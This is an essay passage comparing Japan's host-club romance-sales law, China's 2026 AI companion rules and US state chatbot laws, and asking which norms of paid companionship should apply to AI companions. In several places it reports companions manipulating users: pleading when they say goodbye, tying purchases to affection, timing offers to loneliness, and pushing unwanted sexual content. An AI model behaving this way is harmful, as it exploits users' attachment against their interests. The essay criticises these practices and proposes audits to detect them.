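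Better trials would start with people who already have an AI companion they care about. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked such people to use a generic bot as well, to see whether their feelings about one predicted their feelings about the other. Operators could go further by changing the companions themselves. For example, they could recruit consenting users, stop the companions of a randomly chosen group from pleading when users say goodbye, and ask all participants six months later how they were sleeping, what they had spent and whom they had seen.

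## What happened when such rules became law

Several governments have regulated commercial affection without waiting for such trials. Japan restricted romance sales in June 2025. China's rules for AI companions took effect in July 2026, and by September 2026 twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Japan's law is the best available test of whether a government can stop a business from exploiting its customers' feelings, because it has been in force longest and the clubs and hosts it covers have a strong incentive to get around it.

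### What Japan banned and what it left alone

Japanese customers already had one remedy. According to Osaka Prefecture, a 2018 amendment to the Consumer Contract Act may let a customer cancel a contract, possibly including a host club bill, if the seller won it by unfairly exploiting her affection. But she has to take action against a man she may still love and prove what he led her to believe. The prefecture's consumer advice offices were contacted about host clubs only about 20 times a year, so the remedy probably helped few people.

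The 2025 amendment to the law on amusement businesses lets the authorities act against the club. The official outline, Japanese Law Translation's *Bill to Partially Amend the Act on Control and Improvement*, divides the new rules for clubs into two groups. The "compliance requirements" forbid clubs to mislead customers about charges, exploit customers' romantic feelings to demand orders, or serve customers things they haven't ordered. The "prohibited acts" are intimidating a customer into ordering or paying, and using threats or enticement to demand that she do sex work or appear in pornography to pay her bill. A separate rule bans sex businesses from paying scouts for referrals.

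Only the prohibited acts and the referral payments carry criminal penalties, of up to six months in prison or a ¥1 million fine. A June 2025 paper for Kagoshima's public safety commission marks the compliance requirements "no penalty". Romance sales, which got much of the publicity, are therefore not a crime, although a club that persists in them can lose its licence. The Independent's *Japan cracks down on ‘host bar’ culture after accusations of predatory behaviour* mentions fines of up to ¥300 million, but in the outline that maximum applies to unlicensed businesses.

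The romance rule is also narrower than its name suggests. Under National Police Agency guidance posted by Kyoto Prefecture, a club breaks it only if the customer has feelings for the host and wrongly believes that he feels something similar. He must also know this and use it to press her to order, and the pressure must leave her unable to decide freely. For example, he might tell her that he will be demoted or paid less unless she orders, or, in an AFP report on CTV News, threaten to end the relationship. A National Police Agency poster gives a typical line: if you don't want to break up, order champagne.

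Most of the techniques Takeyama saw at Fantasy would still be legal. Shin could tell a doctoral student that he liked intelligent women, and Daisuke could leave Fumi alone to wonder whose table he was at. Yoshi's plea that his sales were a bit short is less clear. He might break the rule if he implied that he would fall in the club's rankings without his customer's order, because the guidance counts such a fall as a demotion and doesn't require him to say outright that her help was essential.

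A host could object that he really did love the customer, but the guidance lets the authorities infer that he didn't if he was courting other customers in the same way. Ran Sena, who owns a club in Kabukichō, told AFP that the law was "too vague". He asked whether he would have to turn away a client who said she was about to fall in love with him. He wouldn't, because the rule applies only when someone uses her feelings to get an order. But the law is vaguer about subtler pressure, which officials have to judge from the whole conversation.

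The law doesn't ban clubs from letting customers drink on credit either, though some press reports said it did, including SoraNews24's *Why is self-censoring tape appearing all over Tokyo’s host club ads* (2025). The outline lists no such ban, and the guidance includes tabs among the debts that a club may not collect by intimidation, which would make little sense if tabs were illegal. In 2024, the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan proposed a bill that would have required clubs to stop customers from taking on debts out of proportion to their ability to pay. The law already used almost the same words to protect the clubs' own workers from being tied down by debt, so the party was asking for similar protection for customers.

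The police did act against another part of the routine, the rankings. They told clubs to take down billboards that advertised a host's sales or called him "No. 1", and clubs hurriedly covered the slogans with black tape. The Kagoshima paper explains that such adverts encourage a customer to spend heavily to raise the rank of a host she likes. Nakamura Usagi had described the same feeling. But the new guidance covers advertising, so a club can presumably still hang a sales chart by the locker room.

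### The first year in the host clubs

A year after the law took effect, the Mainichi Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported that hosts had adapted. Unseen Japan's *Japan Tried to End the Host Club to Sex Work Pipeline* relays its findings. Tokyo police had made one arrest under the new provisions. At some clubs, hosts now took over customers' tabs as personal debts, to make them look like private matters between host and customer. Hosts and scouts also encouraged customers to take out dubious consumer loans before they came in. Hosts used milder phrases such as "I like you" and "I want to see you", and made more voice and video calls, which left no written record. More clubs asked to see a health insurance card at the door to spot plain-clothes police.

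The personal debts are a real change, but the amendment may not have caused it. Kabukichō's largest association of host clubs had promised that its members would voluntarily give up tabs, and a debt to the host gets around that promise. In Takeyama's day the host was already liable if his customer didn't pay, so the main change is that he is now formally the lender. The guidance also covers these debts, but it only prohibits him from using intimidation to collect them.

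The milder phrases are weaker evidence of evasion. Hosts preferred hints twenty years ago, and the law never banned "I like you" on its own. A host who says it without pressing for an order is obeying a narrow rule. The calls matter more because they leave the police and the customer without evidence. July 2026 slides from the National Police Agency describe one case under the new law, in which a 20-year-old host messaged a customer on social media to coax her into selling sex to pay her bill. Police in Fukuoka arrested him that November, so Mainichi's count of one arrest applies only to Tokyo. He might have escaped arrest if he had called her instead.

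The National Police Agency sees the drop in arrests at host clubs as a sign that the law is working. Mainichi reports a drop from 13 arrests in 2024 to 5 in the past year, presumably in Tokyo. Nationally, police took action against 143 people in 2025, 64 fewer than the year before, and clubs received 251 administrative penalties, 456 fewer, according to Jiji Press' *Fewer People Accused in Japan over Host Clubs in 2025*.

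Arrests would fall if hosts either behaved better or hid their behaviour better. The comparison with 2024 is also a little unfair, because that year began with an unusual crackdown. Police had inspected 729 host clubs, about 70% of the national total, in the last two months of 2023, and more than 200 penalties followed in January and February.

Requests to the police for advice are a somewhat better measure, because they come from the public. The agency's slides show 2,089 requests about host clubs in 2022, 2,675 in 2023, 2,776 in 2024 and 2,369 in 2025. The drop of about 15% in 2025 is encouraging, but the law was in force for only half of that year, and the total was still higher than in 2022. A customer may also be less likely to go to the police if she sees the debt as a private loan from her boyfriend.

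Mainichi's other evidence shows that the harm continues but not whether it has become rarer. Tokyo police had arrested over 30 women for street prostitution since January 2026, and nearly 40% of them, about a dozen, said they were working to pay host club debts. There is no earlier figure for comparison. The newspaper also profiled a woman who ran up a ¥7 million bill in one night and committed crimes to pay it, while her host kept his job. One woman told the paper that the clubs were "more malicious than ever".

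Arrests also provide little evidence about the romance rule, because breaking it isn't a crime. The first order to comply with it apparently came on 18 February 2026. Particle.news' *Japan Issues First Order Under Host-Club Romance‑Solicitation Ban in Kabukicho*, an automated digest of other outlets' reports, names two clubs in the Axel by Acqua group. A club that ignores such an order can be suspended or lose its permit, which probably worries the owner more than the arrest of one host.

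The case of a 27-year-old host at Axel by Acqua shows how hard such charges are to prosecute. Police arrested him for illegal soliciting, accusing him of meeting two women on a dating app, posing as an IT worker and luring them to the club, where they paid ¥1.81 million and ¥6 million. He had brought in about ¥140 million the previous year, 30% of the club's sales. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, saying only that they had considered "various circumstances", according to TokyoReporter's *Kabukicho host who used dating app to lure women to club*.

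Police have since accused him of something more serious. In October 2026 TokyoReporter's *Ex-Kabukicho host arrested for coercing ‘girlfriend’ into sex work* (2026) covered what appears to be his arrest in another case, and police rearrested him on 5 November, along with a scout. Police allege that he persuaded a woman to work in the sex trade by telling her he could quit hosting and travel with her if he made enough in sales (News On Japan's *Kabukicho Host Promises Romantic Getaway to Lure Woman* quotes the alleged words). The police guidance gives a very similar example of enticement, in which a host tells a customer he wants to marry her once he succeeds and asks her to sell sex to raise his sales. Even this part of the law might not have helped Akemi, if Seiya really never asked her for money.

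Police are still enforcing the law. On 25 November 2026, Osaka police inspected 87 nightlife businesses and told 17 to correct violations, according to News On Japan's *Police Crack Down on Osaka Nightclubs*. It is too early to say whether the law has worked, as the police believe, or "hasn't worked", as Unseen Japan concludes. The new rules give the authorities a clearer case against a host who talks a customer into sex work, but most ordinary romance sales can probably continue.

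### China regulates dependence itself

China published draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI at the end of 2025. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) traces the concern behind them partly to American lawsuits over suicides and partly to China's long history of limiting young people's gaming. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July.

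*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarizes China's rules article by article. The rules cover services that simulate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or teaching tools. Operators may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. These bans protect adults as well as children.

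Several duties are more specific:

- Operators must tell users that they are dealing with AI.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation.
- Operators may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind.
- If a user seems to be at risk of suicide, the operator must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
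- Users must receive a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

It isn't clear who gets the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' summary limits it to users who show signs of dependence, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it as a duty to all users. Such reminders seem to be untested, whereas the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support the rule on leaving.

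The draft would also have prohibited AI systems from imitating elderly users' relatives. Latham & Watkins list no such ban in the final version, only guidance, risk warnings and timely help for these users. The Japanese widow who rented a daughter for an afternoon could therefore lawfully have had an AI daughter in China, but a mother there could not lawfully use one of these services to give her child a virtual father.

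The fines are small for a large technology company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a breach endangers someone's life or health. The authorities have stronger powers over market access. An operator must submit a safety assessment before it launches a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that it has done so, and regulators can suspend the service. Just Security points out that the assessment doesn't include emotional dependence as a separate category, which is odd because dependence is one of the rules' main targets.

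### The closures of July 2026

The largest companies took companions away from adults, though nothing in these rules required it. Tencent's Yuanbao removed user-made characters on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two most popular AI apps, closed theirs around 15 July after about ten days' notice. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen had 166 million, though only some of these users had a companion.

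The companies may have found it safer to drop the feature than to work out how much affection the rules allowed. "Continuing emotional interaction" is hard to define, and a company has a lot to lose if a regulator suspends its general assistant over a minor feature. ByteDance also had a separate companion app, Maoxiang, and directed these users there. Maoxiang and many smaller apps kept running.

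Li Linlin, who had been with her AI boyfriend for two years, told Fu that she never got to say goodbye and cried for days. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. The replacement app wasn't the same. Other users had modelled characters on dead partners or relatives and felt they were losing them again. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, uploaded their old chats elsewhere to try to revive the character, or urged others to call the authorities and complain, while some parents were relieved.

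Interviews and social media posts show that a measure against dependence can hurt people who are already dependent, at least when companies apply it overnight, though they can't show how many people grieved or for how long. Ten days is short for the end of a two-year relationship, even with software. The rules require an operator to give notice before closing a service, but the accounts by Latham & Watkins and Just Security mention no minimum period and no duty to help users prepare.

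Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who wasn't very attached to any AI, told Fu that AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Like many others, she suspected that the government wanted women to stop talking to AI boyfriends and have children. The reporting contains no evidence of that motive, but people who believe it are unlikely to see a reminder to take a break as concern for their welfare.

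### American states concentrate on children and crises

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots, but nearly a year later it had taken no enforcement action as a result. States have passed their own laws.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that existed on 1 September. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Several also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

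Ten of the twelve give minors extra protection, generally against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that reward longer use. The laws in Washington and Oregon, for instance, cover messages in which a character acts as if it has been abandoned. Connecticut goes further and forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. California requires a break reminder every three hours, but only for users the operator knows to be minors.

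New York was one of the two exceptions, but it has since passed a second law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January. The law bars operators from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, or that it has emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not flatter children or encourage them to keep secrets. The attorney general can sue for damages and ask a court to shut the chatbot down or have data destroyed.

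California also added to its law in September. Operators there will have to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that parts of New York's law were so broad that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old her essay is excellent, for example, might be flattering her or might be right. Sena made much the same complaint about the host club law.

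### Four kinds of rule compared

| Subject | Japan: host clubs | China: AI companions | American states: AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance used for sales | A club may not use a customer's mistaken belief that a host cares for her to press her to order | No emotional manipulation that leads users of any age to harm their own interests | Rules on emotional manipulation, mainly for minors |
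| Leaving | A host may not threaten to end the relationship unless she orders | The service must stop promptly when asked | Some states restrict pleas from an abandoned character, for minors |
| Disclosure | No misleading statements about charges | Users must know it is AI | Users must know it is AI |
| Age | Under-18s may not enter as customers | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Restrictions on content and design for minors in most of these states |

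Japan's rule on romance would work poorly for software. It applies only if the customer wrongly believes that her feelings are returned, but many people with AI companions think the software feels nothing and get attached anyway. If a character begged such a user to buy a subscription so that it wouldn't forget her, she might pay without being deceived about its feelings. China's rule could cover her, because it depends on whether the operator manipulated her into an unreasonable decision. But it is much vaguer, so a regulator would have to decide which purchases were unreasonable.

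The Japanese test of a host's sincerity, though, treats courting several customers in the same way as evidence that the host doesn't mean it. An operator whose AI companion declares its love to thousands of people would have no defence under that test.

The American laws that Tobey and colleagues describe mostly don't restrict romantic AI companions for adults. An operator may generally let a character plead with a 30-year-old to stay if it discloses that it is selling software and has a crisis procedure, unless another consumer law forbids it. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it among other things of deceiving adults, so the courts may set limits that the companion laws don't.

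The disclosure rules for host clubs and AI companions address different misunderstandings. Host club customers know their companion is human but may not know what the evening costs, so Japan regulates what clubs tell them about charges. The AI laws make sure users know they aren't talking to a person. None of the summaries lists a duty to show adult users what they have spent on a relationship, although China requires operators to let parents restrict a child's spending.

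Age limits are the clearest rules on paper, but every system has trouble enforcing them. Admitting minors was one of the most common offences in the crackdown on host clubs, even though a doorman can see a customer's face. In China, children can register with an adult's phone number or identity number. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, stated only that the app "may" require age verification. When a user turns on the app's minor mode, only four characters remain, all of which help with schoolwork. Most of the American laws apply when the operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, which gives operators some incentive to avoid finding out. Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexual content.

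### Whether conversation logs make evasion harder

Hosts escaped scrutiny partly by making phone calls. An AI company can't escape it so easily, because its own computers generate every word the character says. If the company keeps the logs, an investigator could see what the character said just before a user bought something, and could check this for a million users instead of one. Osaka Prefecture advises people who want to cancel a contract to save emails and LINE messages, and to look for other customers who heard the same lines at the same time. A companion company may have its messages to all of its customers in one database.

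Companion apps would also be easier to inspect than host clubs. A host club can ask for a health insurance card to keep out the police, but Rauh and colleagues could audit companion apps by opening accounts. A regulator could do the same, and say goodbye to each app every month to see how it replies. A company might try to recognise test accounts and treat them better, as a club would treat a known policeman, but it would need to build software for this, and an engineer might report it.

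All this depends on access to the logs, which the operator controls. China requires operators to keep network logs "as required by law", but these may not include full conversations. It also gives users the right to delete their chat history, which is a sensible protection for people who have confided in a companion for two years but means some evidence will disappear. Voice conversations may leave no transcript if the operator chooses not to keep one. California's audits could help if the auditors see real conversations, but an audit of written policies would miss much of what happens in practice, as would reading the rules on the wall at Fantasy.

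Investigators also can't tell from a log what a sentence was meant to do. "I want to see you" looks innocent whether it comes from a host or a chatbot. The police can at least ask whether a host knew what he was doing. But an AI company may have trained its model to keep people talking without telling it to plead, in which case no employee chose the words. Japan's rule depends on what the host knew, so it would be hard to apply in that case. A rule about effects would suit software better. Investigators could compare users who received such messages with similar users who didn't, or obtain the company's own experiments, and see which group spent more.

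Companies can also change the product to fall outside the definition, and logs are of little use against that. Japanese clubs turned tabs into private loans between a host and a customer. In China, a user who loses a companion can describe the same character to a general assistant, which may count as a work tool until someone shows that the interaction has become emotional and ongoing. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules are unlikely to reach companies abroad. Users who upload their old messages to another app may choose one that no regulator monitors.

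## Which norms carry over to AI companions, and why

Lawmakers in Japan, China and the American states each chose particular behaviours to forbid, but none had a general account of which human rules suit software. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt at one. It starts with a chatbot that tells a lonely, depressed user that it has to change the subject and that he should look for help elsewhere. That reply would be a serious fault in a mental health app but might be a sensible limit in a maths tutor, because the two have different roles.

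### What a norm takes for granted

Earp and colleagues explain roles by four functions that a relationship can serve. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting anything particular in return. Transaction means trading benefits and keeping count. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sex and romance. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others. A parent who doesn't feed a hungry child does something terrible, but a restaurant owner does nothing wrong by refusing to feed a customer who won't pay. In an American sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than how closely related or socially close two people were.

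Paid companions are hard to place in this scheme because they combine functions that people usually keep apart. A cuddler sells caring behaviour under a contract that rules out mating. A host sells his company but acts as though the relationship were a romance, so that his customer stops keeping count. Many rules in these trades stop clients from mistaking one function for another.

Some norms also rest on assumptions about the people who follow them. Flatmates who take turns cleaning, for example, assume that it is a chore for both of them. Earp and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that current AI systems have no conscious experience and no welfare. If so, an AI companion can't get tired, be repaid or consent to anything, and norms about considering a companion's needs don't apply to it. Users may follow these norms anyway, and spend an evening comforting a program that has told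 them it is sad.

An AI relationship also has a third party, the company. Earp and colleagues compare this arrangement to a family that employs a nanny. If the parents had to let the nanny go, they would prepare the child for it because they love the child, but the company has no such motive. In early 2023 Replika's maker briefly removed erotic role-play, which in Earp and colleagues' terms took mating out of the relationship and left only care. Muldoon and Parke (2025) report in *Cruel companionship* that some users were so distraught that moderators of Reddit forums posted suicide prevention information.

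Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes the norms people have and can't show which of them are right. Many people expect some jealousy from a girlfriend, for example, but that doesn't settle whether xAI should have told Ani to shout at users.

### Whom did the rule protect?

Whether a rule of paid companionship should carry over to AI companions depends mostly on whom it protected and whether that person still exists when software does the job. The rule may have protected the client, the worker, a third party such as the bride's parents, or the trade's reputation. The client still exists, so rules that protect clients should normally carry over. A rule that protected only the worker lapses, and one that protected both needs rewriting to protect the client alone. Rules that protected the trade's reputation deserve the least deference, because some, such as a ban on mildly suggestive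 profile photos, may do little for anyone in a session.

If this test looked only at a rule's purpose, it would discard limits that existed for the worker's sake but often protected the client by accident. For example, when a cuddler goes home because she is tired, her client goes home too. It is therefore worth also asking what a rule did in practice. Because the test starts from human rules, it can't reveal problems that no human companion ever caused, such as a partner whose memory depends on the user's payment plan.

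| Rule | Whom it protected in the human trades | With an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| An open commercial frame | Client | Carries over, and has to cover the company as well as the software |
| No selling through affection | Client | Carries over |
| Sessions that end | Worker, and client by accident | Changes into limits that the user sets |
| Free exit | Client | Carries over, with an exception for emergencies |
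| Asking for consent | Client and worker | Changes, so that only the companion has to ask |
| The worker's right to refuse | Worker | Lapses, unless people write the replies or AI systems have interests |
| No deceiving outsiders | Third parties | Carries over |
| Referral to other help | Client, and worker to some extent | Carries over, alongside the companion's own support |

### Paying and leaving

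When the commercial arrangement is open, the client can judge whether she is getting what she pays for. Maria, who paid by the click to write to a man who didn't exist, could not. Users of AI companions need the same protection, so the norm of openness carries over. Part of it is already in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while Claude is playing a character.

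A user can know that her companion is software and still forget that a company profits from it. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) worries about advertising inside the chat. If a companion recommends a brand of tea to a user who has just told it about her divorce, she will probably take this as a friend's advice. Figueroa wants a firm separation between commercial and non-commercial conversation, and a ban on undisclosed promotion in intimate exchanges. Companies may also make money from users' data. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties.

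Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma that gives companies a reason not to be too open about the commercial relationship. If the company keeps reminding the user of it, she may feel that the companion doesn't really care about her. If it doesn't remind her, she may confide things she would otherwise have kept to herself. Choosing when to disclose removes much of this difficulty. A theatre prints the price on the ticket and doesn't repeat it during the play. An operator could likewise tell users what the service costs and who profits when they sign up, at every purchase and in a monthly statement, but not during conversations. This doesn't help a user who confides too much, but limits on what the company may do with her confidences would protect her better than another reminder.

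The rule against selling through affection also protects the client, and it applies more strongly to software. When Yoshi told a customer that his own sales were a bit short, it was at least sometimes true, and he would suffer for the shortfall. An AI character has no living expenses, so it would be false for it to claim that it needs a subscription. Low individual prices can also add up. In one case that Figueroa mentions, a man had spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend by the time his wife found out, though the total doesn't show how much of that spending the character encouraged.

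The rule allows an operator to charge for a companion, but not to use the attachment that develops to sell something else. It wouldn't abolish companion apps, even if they sell nothing except affection. A professional cuddler also charges for closeness, but she sets her price before the session and doesn't raise it while she is holding the client.

The norm of free exit carries over almost unchanged. In the farewell experiments, people who got a plain goodbye left promptly, so users lose nothing by getting one. Leaving for good is harder, because many users worry about what will happen to the companion. A cuddler's client doesn't have this worry, because the cuddler has a life of her own. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoints, and cites research in which Replika users described guilt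 and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting an account or leaving it idle. It quotes one man who cared what happened to his Replika and wondered how it would go on if he could no longer talk to it.

Knox and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset their young owners, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. A companion app could offer a similar ending. This might reinforce the belief of a user who already thinks the character is alive, so the operator should make it optional and also let users close the account and keep their chats without it.

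The strongest reason to limit free exit is that some people who say goodbye are thinking of suicide. A cheerful "See you tomorrow!" would be a terrible reply to one of them. The rule needs an exception for signs of danger, but the exception should allow only offers of help. It should not let a character say it can't live without the user, because that gives a desperate person one more thing to feel guilty about.

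### Three hours a day

Workers need sessions to end so that they can rest. Software doesn't need rest, so the client loses a stopping point that he didn't have to choose for himself. Price used to provide another, but the figures show that it no longer does.

Cuddlist's minimum rate is $80 an hour. At that rate, three hours a day for 30 days would cost $7,200. Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99, presumably per month, so the same 90 hours would cost about 11 cents an hour, roughly one 720th of the cuddler's price. Messaging with a paid human costs much less than cuddling but still far more than the app. At Tree Hollow Y, the Chinese shop that charged 5 yuan for half an hour of messages, 90 hours would have cost 900 yuan, or about $130.

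The price of the next hour matters more than the average price. A cuddler's client has to decide whether each additional hour is worth $80, while an app subscriber can have it at no extra charge. Someone with $400 a month to spend can buy five hours of cuddling, but his use of the app is limited by his free time. Using it for three hours a day, or 90 hours a month, would take up nearly a fifth of most people's waking time.

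Price was a crude form of protection, though. It excluded poor people altogether, and it didn't save Akemi from ruin. Overuse leads to debt when companionship is expensive. A flat monthly fee keeps the user's savings fairly safe, but it doesn't protect his sleep, work or friendships. Going back to hourly charges would be a mistake, because they would give the operator a reason to prolong every conversation, and the cost would fall hardest on people who have nobody else to talk to.

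An advantage of a flat subscription fee is that each extra hour of use adds to the operator's computing costs and brings in nothing directly, though heavy use may make the user more likely to renew. With advertising, the operator would again profit from every hour, but unlike the cuddler's client, the user wouldn't see how much each hour brings in. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by Ark Invest, an investment firm, that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising could increase this fivefold. Ninety hours would then bring in $13.50 instead of $2.70.

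The best replacement for closing time is probably a limit that users set for themselves in advance. Earp and colleagues discuss AI caregivers that could overrule a competent adult who had given permission beforehand, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. Similarly, a user could choose a limit of an hour a day. The companion would end the conversation when the hour was up, and any change to the limit would take effect the next morning.

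Many users of AI companions value constant availability most, and a lonely person may need it most in the middle of the night, which is a good reason not to impose the same time limit on everyone. No trial has shown that time limits help these users, so for now operators should offer optional limits and measure their effects.

### Rules that protected the worker

A cuddler who asks her client "Would you like my arm around your shoulder?" protects him from touch he doesn't want, and he protects her in the same way by asking first. With an AI companion, asking the user still has an obvious purpose, but philosophers disagree about whether the user needs the AI's consent. Earp and colleagues report that some think sex with a robot can only be simulated rape, because a robot can't consent, while others reply that consent isn't needed from something without feelings.

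Users have feelings, and software can harass them by text. A study cited by Muldoon and Parke found about 800 reports of characters introducing unsolicited sexual content and ignoring commands to stop, all in Replika's Google Play reviews. Some of these users had said they wanted only a friend. A companion should therefore ask before it turns a conversation sexual, and treat an evasive answer as a no. Ani's reported instructions rule out such questions as unnatural, but professional cuddlers ask them without ruining the session.

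A better objection to one-way consent is that people who never have to ask a companion might stop asking one another. The little evidence that Earp and colleagues give is reassuring. A 2019 study suggested that people's manners towards digital assistants didn't affect their manners towards humans, and meta-analyses of violent video games have found no clear link with real violence. But asking a smart speaker for the weather is very different from a two-year romance, so the question is still open. An app could offer characters that expect the user to ask, which some people might find useful practice, but the evidence doesn't justify requiring everyone to ask.

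The worker's right to refuse, which Michael Asia lacked, is the clearest case of a norm that doesn't carry over, because if nobody writes the replies, nobody needs that protection. If people write some of the replies, or read them as moderators, those people still have the right, and an operator shouldn't be able to remove it by calling the product AI. The right would also apply if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own. Earp and colleagues assume they don't, but can't rule it out.

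Refusal also matters to clients, because being accepted means more when the other person could have said no. An AI companion may be unable to provide that kind of acceptance. Muldoon and Parke draw on earlier feminist work to criticise the fantasy of care from "entities that cannot refuse or reciprocate", which is close to Sandel's complaint about bought friendship. An operator could make the character refuse now and then, but the user would only seem to have been chosen. Operators could also easily abuse this feature, as with the AI boyfriend whose quarrels used up one woman's free messages.

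An AI companion may still need to refuse some requests, such as those for advice on self-harm. Refusing protects the user, so it is justified whether or not the request bothers the software. The companion should give that reason rather than pretend to be hurt.

### Outsiders and other help

The rule against deceiving outsiders carries over to AI companions, because software that plays a relative can deceive the same people a rented relative does. The rule may matter more for software, which makes the deception easier. Hayato and Miyabi had to rehearse in cafés before they could convince his parents that they were in love. An AI posing as a fiancée who lived abroad could send the parents affectionate messages for months with almost no effort or expense. Anthropic's constitution says that when Claude negotiates on somebody's behalf, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side,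 even though it doesn't represent their interests. A companion could show the same honesty and consideration to its user's mother.

Some outsiders ask for things they have no right to, like the hospital that insisted on a relative before it would operate. A human agency can meet the client and judge whether a lie is excusable, but an operator with a million users can't check their stories, so it has more reason to keep to a strict rule against the companion lying to other people. That rule doesn't oblige users to tell their friends about the relationship, even though secrecy can be bad for them.

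Referral to other help protects clients who need more than company and workers who aren't equipped to help them. People need that help whether they're talking to a person or an AI, so the norm carries over to AI companions. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to respond with compassion to someone with thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to point them towards a helpline, a professional, or trusted friends or family.

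A referral can also be a way to get rid of someone. DeepSeek's chatbot advised a woman who loved it to love someone in the real world, which hurt her and changed nothing. Earp and colleagues also note that AI may be the only support available where carers are scarce or overwhelmed by a disaster. A companion should therefore keep talking to the user while it suggests other help. In ordinary conversation it can be less formal, for example by asking about the colleague the user had lunch with last week.

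### A ban on romance sales that an auditor could test

Japan's ban on romance sales depends on what the host knows and what his customer wrongly believes. A version for AI companions could leave out both and look only at what happens around a sale. It might say:

- The companion may not give its feelings, its needs or the future of the relationship as a reason to spend money.
- The operator may not use signs of a user's distress or affection to decide when to make an offer or what to charge.
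- The companion may not treat the user more coldly because he has declined to buy.

To test the ban on emotional reasons for buying, an auditor would open accounts, follow a script until each offer appeared, decline it and save the surrounding messages. Two people who didn't know which company the messages came from would then mark any that linked the purchase to affection. A plain notice that voice messages cost $5 a month would pass. Muldoon and Parke describe users who received locked, pay-to-listen recordings with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". That text would fail, even if every recipient knew that the character was software.

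To test whether a companion times its offers to users' loneliness, an auditor has to compare lonely conversations with others. Suppose 200 test accounts tell the companion that they are lonely, and 200 others talk about cooking for just as long. If an offer follows within ten messages in 60 of the lonely conversations and 20 of the cooking ones, the rates are 30% and 10%. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor wouldn't need to show that anyone at the company intended it. The auditor could also use the same accounts to check whether lonely users saw higher prices.

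To test whether a companion turns cold after a user declines an offer, the auditor could send it identical messages before and after declining, and send the same messages from control accounts that never received an offer. People would then rate the warmth of the replies without knowing which were which. All the accounts would have to be on the same plan, because paying customers may get a better model that writes warmer replies.

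These checks would catch much of what happened at Fantasy. Yoshi's line about his sales would fail the check on wording. Daisuke left a customer alone until she ordered another bottle, without having to say anything, and a companion that did the same would fail the check on coldness.

The rule is awkward to apply in some cases. For example, many users enjoy buying their companion a virtual hat, and its delight is part of what they are paying for. The rule would allow a shop, and it would allow the companion to thank the user, who has already decided to buy by then. It would not allow the companion to encourage the purchase by hinting that it is cold. An auditor might also check whether the companion's thanks become more passionate as the hats get more expensive.

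Audits that use new accounts would miss anything that develops over years. An audit of Akemi's first month with her host, for example, might have found very little. Regulators would need to run the same checks on long-standing users' conversation logs, with names removed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

OpenAI already publishes tests of roughly this kind for its general models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The Model Spec pairs difficult requests with examples of good and bad replies, and OpenAI has released test scenarios that cover as much of it as possible. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults that they can change. It also commits OpenAI to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or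 "non-beneficial time-on-site".

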